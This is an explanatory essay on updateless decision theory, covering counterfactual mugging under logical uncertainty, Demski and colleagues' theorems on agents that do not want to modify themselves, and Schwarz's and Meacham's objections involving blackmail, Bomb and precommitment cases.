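*Doubts about Updatelessness*, a post that grew out of a discussion with Demski, gives a partial answer. Suppose an auxiliary bit matches the bit used in a mugging 75% of the time. The agent wins $2 on a 1 if it would have paid $1 on a 0. Always paying is worth $0.50. If the agent looks at the auxiliary bit and agrees to pay only when it is 1, its policy is worth

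0.5 × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1) = $0.625

Looking at the auxiliary bit before choosing a policy is better as long as Omega keeps that bit the same when it imagines the other outcome. The post suggests that an agent should learn everything the predictor would hold fixed before choosing a policy. This applies to mathematics the same reasoning as the demonstration flips in the mugging with a biased coin.

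With mathematics, however, it is hard to specify what Omega holds fixed. To forecast what an agent would do if an odd digit were even, Omega has to imagine calculations giving wrong results. But an inductor's traders compute pi by every efficient method, including some that nobody has invented yet and some that check themselves for errors. Omega might alter the obvious calculations and miss the others. An inductor that is completely fooled becomes confident that the digit is even and refuses to pay. One that is only partly fooled still gives a high probability to the digit being odd, so it expects a policy of paying to cost almost nothing. Omega then rewards only the partly fooled inductor. *Doubts about Updatelessness* concludes that the problem is unfair, since the reward depends on how an agent calculates and not on what it does.

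### Updating on calculations alone

A commenter on Soto's post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) proposed avoiding this trouble by staying updateless about observations but updating fully on calculations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly. It pays when Omega tosses a coin and refuses when Omega uses a digit of pi that the agent has already calculated. The commenter accepted this loss because muggings based on mathematics seem rare, and thought an agent that expected one could commit in advance to paying.

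Soto had several objections. Philosophers such as W. V. Quine have argued that no sharp line separates facts we know by reasoning from facts we know by observation. Even if every agent drew the line in the same place, some agents might still exploit others that updated on their calculations, and bargaining between agents that can predict each other might have the same structure as the mugging. An agent also has to decide whether to bind itself before it has thought much, so it may bind itself badly. The reader didn't see the problem with the line, since we can give an agent a prior over possible worlds and a channel for observations, and count everything it computes internally as a calculation.

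The reader's distinction seems clear enough to me for a program with a well-defined input. But the rule has a drawback beyond exotic muggings. A weaker predictor's forecast is also the result of a calculation, so an agent that has worked out the forecast will take both boxes.

### Belief states as observations

Other researchers still want one treatment for both kinds of uncertainty. Demski, Soto and Alex Appel worked on this in a technical report, *Logically Updateless Decision-Making* (2023), which adds conditions to logical induction to define a version of UDT. Demski and colleagues later judged that version not very good, and in 2025 they sketched a different approach.

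Demski and colleagues want an agent to use what it calculates unless it has a good reason not to. For ordinary facts, UDT achieves this by choosing a response to each possible observation. But when an agent thinks for longer, many of its probabilities change together, including those of statements it has neither proved nor refuted. They therefore treat the agent's complete set of beliefs as its observation, so a policy becomes a function from belief states to acts.

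At any time, an inductor has prices for only finitely many statements. A statement that describes a complete price list must mention every item on it, so it is far longer than any statement that has a price. The inductor therefore doesn't supply the probabilities that the agent needs to average over its possible belief states.

Sam Eisenstat's unpublished Bayesian Logical Induction fills this gap. Call a statement "small" if the inductor has a real price for it and "large" if it doesn't. No trader has bet on the large statements yet, so we can choose their probabilities without giving anyone a way to profit. Eisenstat chooses them so that, if the agent conditions on tomorrow's price list being L, its probability for any statement is the price in L. Today's price must also be the average of tomorrow's possible prices:

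P(S) = Σ P(tomorrow's list is L) · L(S)

Here P is today's probability, L(S) is the price of statement S in list L, and the sum runs over a finite set of rounded price lists. Suppose the price of "the digit is even" is 0.5 today and will be either 0.9 or 0.3 tomorrow. The equation gives the list with 0.9 a probability of 1/3 and the list with 0.3 a probability of 2/3, because 1/3 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.3 = 0.5. If the price rises to 0.9, the agent's new belief is its old belief conditional on the list with 0.9, so thinking has the form of ordinary Bayesian updating, with the price list as the observation.

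The result is still a logical inductor, because the prices of small statements change only by rounding, as long as the rounding becomes more precise quickly enough. But an agent can also satisfy the equation by being certain that tomorrow's prices will equal today's. It would then give any change in prices probability zero, so conditioning on a change would be undefined. Demski and colleagues consider the construction incomplete for this reason.

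The agent also has to evaluate its responses. A statement such as "my policy maps this belief state to paying" is large, so the agent must extend what it knows about small statements to large ones. Demski and colleagues suggest two further conditions. The first is that the expected values of two quantities should add up to the expected value of their sum. The second, which they credit to Soto, is that an agent should believe a general claim about each particular case at least as strongly as it believes the claim about every case, however long the description of the case. If the agent is confident that, for any belief state, Omega rewards a policy of paying in that state, it would then also be confident that this holds for the belief state it is considering.

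They conjecture that some version of these conditions would make UDT 1.0 work for an agent that is uncertain about mathematics. They haven't proved it, and their theorems about agents that don't want to modify themselves don't use the construction.

### Work since March 2025

In *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), a call for people to work on agents that trust their future selves, Demski had described this area as having the clearest open problems. The next paper, *Communication & Trust*, instead allowed for the chance that any act might disrupt the agent's own computation. Demski's *Understanding Trust Project Update* (January 2026) calls that paper an incremental improvement.

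*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* further relaxes the assumption of unlimited calculation. One of the 2025 theorems requires an agent to know how valuable its best future response will be before it knows which response that is. The follow-up allows an error of ε in this estimate and shows that, if everything else in the proof holds exactly, self-modification can seem at most ε better to the agent. It then considers the kind of agent Oesterheld and colleagues designed, which tests hypotheses that recommend acts and promise payoffs. Over many rounds with stable payoffs, the average advantage of self-modification falls to zero.

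This result requires that the agent's responses to different observations be independent or that the agent keep trying every combination of them. Otherwise, it may settle for a worse policy. The proof also assumes the coherence conditions that Demski and colleagues only suggested, so it doesn't confirm their conjecture. Because the agent evaluates its policy at each round's current prices, the theorem gives it no reason to pay once those prices reflect the digit of pi.

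In *Coherent Care*, Demski still lists which mathematical truths the prior should include as one of the main philosophical problems for supporters of UDT. According to MATS's *Abram Demski*, Demski's 2026 mentoring project uses logical inductors to study when one reasoner should trust another, but the reasoners it studies update.

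## Whether an agent would keep the rule, and should act on it

An EDT agent that expects to face transparent Newcomb can foresee that it will take both boxes and will probably find the large one empty, so it has a reason to abandon EDT for a rule of taking only the large box. Meacham calls a rule self-recommending if an agent using it to compare ways of behaving would rank the rule's own behavior among the best. EDT can fail this test even for agents that expect to update correctly, keep the same utilities and keep following EDT.

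A UEDT agent should pass this test more easily, because it already does what looked best in advance. Demski and colleagues worked out conditions under which such an agent would not want to change itself. They had AI systems in mind, where a safeguard is of little use if the system would prefer to remove it. Even if an agent would never want to replace UEDT, it is a separate question whether it should hand over $100 once it knows that the coin landed tails.

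### Rewriting oneself

In Demski and colleagues' model, some acts are self-modifying, meaning that they fix the agent's response to one or more other observations. Each self-modifying act has a harmless counterpart that looks the same from outside, as when a robot only pretends to use a soldering iron on its circuits. To find a policy's effective policy, we replace each self-modifying act with its counterpart and write in the responses the act would have forced. We repeat this until no self-modifying acts remain. Demski and colleagues assume that this process always ends and has only one possible result.

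Suppose the agent in Parfit's hitchhiker has a soldering iron in the desert. Its policy is to rewire itself so that it will pay the driver, though its original program would have refused to pay in the city. The effective policy is to pretend to rewire itself and then pay.

The theorem assumes Policy Fairness, which means that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. In the desert, the driver must respond to whether the agent will pay, not to what makes it pay. An environment can fairly punish agents for walking east, because they could walk another way, but it can't fairly punish them for being written in C++ instead of Python. The theorem needs some assumption of this kind because an environment could otherwise punish agents just for keeping their rule.

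The proof for an agent that chooses its whole policy at once is short:

1. Let π be any policy that includes self-modification, and let eff(π) be its effective policy.
2. Since eff(π) contains no self-modifying acts, it is its own effective policy.
3. The two policies therefore have the same effective policy, so by Policy Fairness they have the same expected utility.
4. Every self-modifying policy thus has an equally good alternative without self-modification, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

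The agent may still be indifferent to rewiring itself. An EDT agent in the desert would prefer to rewire itself, because it knows that it would otherwise refuse to pay in the city. Doing so raises its expected utility from −$990,000 to −$10,990.

Policy Fairness is a condition on the agent's beliefs, and for an evidential agent it can fail even if nobody punishes the agent. In the gene problem, a policy of refusing the $1,000 was associated with a 25% chance of having the gene, so it was worth −$250,000. Suppose that, under the prior, agents who rewire themselves to refuse have only a 20% chance of having the gene. Rewiring is then worth −$200,000, so a UEDT agent rewires itself to refuse, even though it would have refused anyway.

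Stability also doesn't show that the policy is good. The proof doesn't depend on where the expected utilities come from or on whether the prior is sensible. An agent that refuses to pay Omega because its prior gives too much weight to Lizard World will also see no reason to change itself.

### Trusting a later choice

Demski and colleagues find this first theorem unsatisfying because the agent makes only one choice, so it never has to trust a later decision that it can't yet predict. The other theorems therefore concern UDT 1.0.

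A UDT 1.0 agent can have a good reason to modify itself. In the button experiment, suppose the agent could also respond to the first press by pressing green and rewiring itself to press green the second time. This option is worth $10, while an ordinary green press is worth $2 and a red press $4, so the agent prefers to rewire itself. It then behaves like a UDT 1.1 agent.

The second theorem excludes such cases by assuming Policy Coordination. This means that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual one, each of that policy's responses must also look at least as good when the agent considers that response alone. If the agent's actual policy includes a self-modifying act, the effective policy is equally good by Policy Fairness, so its ordinary act must look at least as good as the self-modifying one. The agent therefore can't strictly prefer to modify itself. Demski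 and colleagues call their own assumption "bold and unjustifiable" because it amounts to saying that the agent believes its decisions are good.

Their third theorem replaces Policy Coordination with assumptions that make the agent reason about its later choice:

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | A self-modifying act changes exactly one response, to a different observation, and can't force another self-modification. |
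| Fine-Grained Fairness | A self-modifying act is worth as much as its harmless counterpart would be if the agent were going to give the forced response anyway. |
| Faith in Joint Argmax | The agent expects the later half of the best pair of responses to be worth at least as much when it knows only that its calculation will find it as when it knows what it is. |
| Action Coordination | The agent is certain that the later response that looks best alone also belongs to the best pair. |
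| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it may not know what UDT 1.0 will recommend. |

In the desert, the argument runs as follows:

1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, rewiring itself to pay is worth the same to the agent as pretending to rewire itself and paying anyway.
2. This is no better than the best pair of an ordinary act now and a response in the city.
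3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the agent expects to do at least as well if it performs the best ordinary act now and later gives whatever response its calculation finds for the city.
4. By Action Coordination, this is the response that UDT 1.0 would choose in the city by itself.
5. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent already expects to give that response, so it gains nothing by rewiring itself.

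This agent trusts its later self because of how that self will decide, without having to know the decision. The price is Faith in Joint Argmax, which Demski and colleagues consider too strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found the move. Suppose the agent can see that paying is worth −$10,990 but thinks there is a 10% chance that its calculation in the city will favor refusing. Leaving itself alone is then worth

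0.9 × (−$10,990) + 0.1 × (−$990,000) = −$108,891

and it would give up almost $98,000 to be rewired.

The limits on self-modification are also severe. Demski and colleagues expect that they can relax them, but not completely for agents that learn. If a modification changes an agent forever, the agent can never finish observing the consequences. The model also treats every self-modification as certain to work.

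All three theorems take the conditional expected utilities as given, but these are undefined for any act that the agent is certain to reject. Pruss (2026) points out in *A problem with perfectly rational agents and decision theory* that an agent that knows it is perfectly rational is certain to reject an option it can see is worse, so that option's conditional expected utility is undefined.

Knowledge of Decision Procedure makes a UDT 1.0 agent certain of its rule, which brings the agent close to this position. The theorems describe what such an agent would prefer if it had suitable conditional expectations, but not how it could get them.

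### Ruin for the sake of a dollar

The objection to acting on updateless advice is most intuitive when the stakes are lopsided. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Schwarz imagines someone who has done something that would ruin her if it became public. A blackmailer will keep it secret for $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and the victim is certain that she will never be in a similar situation again. Under functional decision theory (FDT), she should refuse, because blackmailers tend not to target people who would refuse. Schwarz calls this recommendation insane, since the victim already faces the demand and "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

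UEDT gives the same advice if the blackmailer is accurate enough. Let ruin be as bad as losing $1,000,000, and let e be the chance that the blackmailer mispredicts her response. A policy of refusing then costs $1,000,000e on average, and a policy of paying costs $1 × (1 − e). With e at 1%, refusing costs $10,000 and paying costs 99 cents, so a UEDT agent pays. It refuses only if e is below about one in a million. A commenter made a similar point in defense of FDT, and Schwarz answered that the objection needs only one case in which the blackmailer is reliable enough. For example, if e is one in ten million, refusing costs 10 cents on average, so a UEDT agent refuses, and in the rare case where it gets the demand, it accepts ruin rather than pay $1.

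William MacAskill's Bomb case is more extreme. In one version, an agent must take one of two transparent boxes. Taking the right box will cover the agent's home in glitter. A long-dead predictor put a bomb in the left box if it forecast that the agent, on seeing a bomb there, would take the right box. Otherwise the left box is empty. The predictor makes one mistake in a trillion trillion cases, and the agent sees a bomb. Suppose the glitter is as bad as losing $100. UEDT then recommends taking the left box and burning to death, unless that death is as bad as losing more than about $10²⁶.

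Supporters of these theories point out that agents who follow such advice do better. Schwarz replies that this depends on how we measure success. In transparent Newcomb with a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the results are:

| | EDT agent | UEDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Large box full | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Large box empty | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Average over both | $11,000 | $990,010 |

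The EDT agent does at least as well whatever it sees, but it nearly always sees an empty box. Schwarz accepts that an engineer who wants an agent to do well over its lifetime should look at the average, but prefers to judge acts by comparing how well agents do in a wide range of decision problems, however they came to face them. By that standard, selfish CDT agents generally do better than selfish FDT agents.

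Even the engineer might not choose UEDT. If someone is going to punish every agent that uses a particular theory, it would be unwise to build one. Schwarz would build a CDT agent that cares about others and has some pride. An agent that cares as much about its twin's prison sentence as its own will cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, and one that hates giving in will refuse a blackmailer. A critic objected that this confuses what an agent wants with how it pursues it. An agent proud enough to refuse the $1 demand will also refuse however unreliable the blackmailer is, and at 99% accuracy this costs it an average of $10,000 that a UEDT agent would have kept.

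In Schwarz's Procreation case, which involves no threat, having children would make my life miserable, but I have reason to think my father faced the same choice and used the same theory. If the theory recommended not having children, I might never have existed, and I would rather be miserable than not exist. So FDT recommends having children. UEDT does too, under a prior that leaves my existence uncertain. If a miserable life is worth 10, a good life 100 and no life 0, having children is the better policy when a policy of not having them would give me less than a 10% chance of existing.

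Critics replied that the story is inconsistent, since my father's existence didn't depend on his choice in the way mine does. Schwarz answered that I only need reason to believe he faced the same choice. If the case is coherent, it is harder for UEDT than blackmail. Refusing blackmail makes most agents with that policy better off. Here, everyone who follows the advice has a worse life than they could have had, and the only gain is that more of them exist.

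### A good commitment and a good act

These cases suggest that it can be good to be the kind of agent that refuses and still be wrong to refuse. In a discussion with Schmied, who writes about decision theory on Substack, a reader compared this to the dispute between act and rule utilitarianism. Just as the best rule to live by sometimes requires an act that isn't the best available, the most rational procedure to adopt need not produce the rational act. Schmied replied that supporters of updateless theories make the much stranger claim that the act itself is correct. Schmied agrees with them but thinks that they haven't properly explained why and that any explanation leads into metaphysics.

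UEDT can be defended more modestly by accepting the reader's distinction and treating it as a theory of what to commit to. Someone could resolve today to always do whatever it would have been good to commit to. If she is later blackmailed, she refuses out of loyalty to her earlier self, much as people keep promises that have become burdensome. She doesn't have to believe that refusing is in her interest. This makes the advice easier to understand, but the defense applies only to people who have already made the commitment. In the case as Nesov described it, the agent first thinks about the question when Omega asks for $100, and this defense gives that agent no reason to pay.

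Some defenders think that this person should pay as well, and they appeal to consistency. Turning back on the way to a shop makes sense if you learn that it has closed, but it would be odd if you had already decided to go even if it was closed. Someone who thinks about counterfactual mugging in advance has already considered the case in which the coin lands tails, and sees that paying in that case is the better policy. When the coin does land tails, she learns nothing that she hadn't taken into account. These defenders say that since we study decision theory to guide later choices, we should judge a rule by what we expect from it now.

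Critics find this circular, because paying does better on average only if the average includes the outcome in which the coin landed heads, and they deny that this outcome still matters. Defenders can reply that it is also circular to judge each act by its expected utility in the situation where the agent performs it, because that standard assumes the agent should update.

Critics ask why an agent should do what was reasonable by its initial beliefs. Meacham replies, roughly, that this begs the question if "reasonable" means maximizing expected utility by the agent's current beliefs. Meacham thinks we should accept a rule to the extent that it gives the intuitively correct advice. That is a fair test, but it can't settle a dispute with Schwarz, who has different intuitions about the cases. Schwarz also says that neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises. The counterfactual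 prisoner's dilemma comes closest to a neutral case, because an agent who always pays does better there than one who never pays, however the coin lands.

Another reply to Schwarz is that the person facing the demand may exist only hypothetically, in the blackmailer's forecast. Schwarz is sure of being real and sees no argument that the forecast is relevant to the choice. The reply also depends on the blackmailer running a simulation.

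Meacham acknowledges a different kind of odd result. An alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere at a bar but believes that she will probably drink if she goes. Suppose a sober evening there is worth 10, a drunken one −100 and staying home 0, and her chance of drinking if she goes is 80%. An EDT agent values going at 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−100) = −78 and stays home. A UEDT agent considers only worlds in which it carries out its whole policy, so doubts about whether it will do so don't enter the calculation. It values the policy of going and not drinking at 10, and it goes. This is good advice for an agent that will stick to its policy, but dangerous for a person who may not.

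### Committing in advance

Someone who shares Schwarz's intuitions might keep ordinary EDT and make commitments where they help. An EDT agent that can bind itself gets nearly the same results as a UEDT agent in the usual problems, provided it acts in time:

| Problem | What the EDT agent commits to | It must commit before it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent Newcomb | taking one box if the large box is full | what is in the boxes |
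| Counterfactual mugging | paying on tails | how the coin landed |
| XOR blackmail | refusing to pay | that the letter has arrived |
| Bets on the Yankees | always betting on the Yankees | whether it will win the bet |

In transparent Newcomb, the agent can commit even after the predictor has filled the boxes, as long as the agent hasn't looked at them. Its commitment is still good evidence about the forecast.

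Resolving to take one box isn't enough for an EDT agent. Meacham distinguishes binding oneself, which adds an option to the decision problem, from having the willpower to carry out a plan. An EDT agent with perfect willpower still takes both boxes if it remains an EDT agent when it sees them. To take one box, it needs something that changes its options or payoffs, such as a deposit of $1,001 that it gets back only if it takes one box. Once it has paid the deposit, taking one box leaves it a dollar better off, whatever it sees. The deposit raises its expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000, so it would pay a fee of up to $979,000 for the arrangement. But it would pay even a small fee only if it foresaw that it would otherwise take both boxes. A UEDT agent takes one box without a deposit and without having to predict its later choice.

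The philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne have argued that a theory isn't at fault if the only agents it leads into trouble are those who can't bind themselves. Meacham rejects this. An agent who can bind itself faces a different problem, and doing well in that problem doesn't justify the theory's advice in the original one. An omniscient agent would avoid the trouble too, but we don't excuse a theory's bad advice on that ground. The inability to bind would be an excuse if no rule could do better without binding, but a rule that evaluates whole policies by the agent's initial beliefs does better.

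Sometimes the chance to commit comes too late. Nesov's agent learns the rules and the result together, so an EDT agent in its place would never want to bind itself to pay. Meacham considers an agent whose very first beliefs already include what is in the transparent boxes. An EDT agent that can bind itself then takes both boxes, and so does a UEDT agent with those beliefs as its prior. Meacham doesn't count this against EDT, because the agent never expected to do better by taking one box.

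An EDT agent can bind itself once, without foreseeing each problem, to follow whichever policy looks best by its current beliefs. From then on it is a UEDT agent with those beliefs as its prior. Like any agent that adopts UEDT partway through its life, it will still refuse to pay in a mugging if it already knew, when it bound itself, that the coin had landed tails. To pay there, it would need a prior that leaves out some of what it knew then, and by its standards at the time, adopting such a prior would cost it $100 and gain it nothing.
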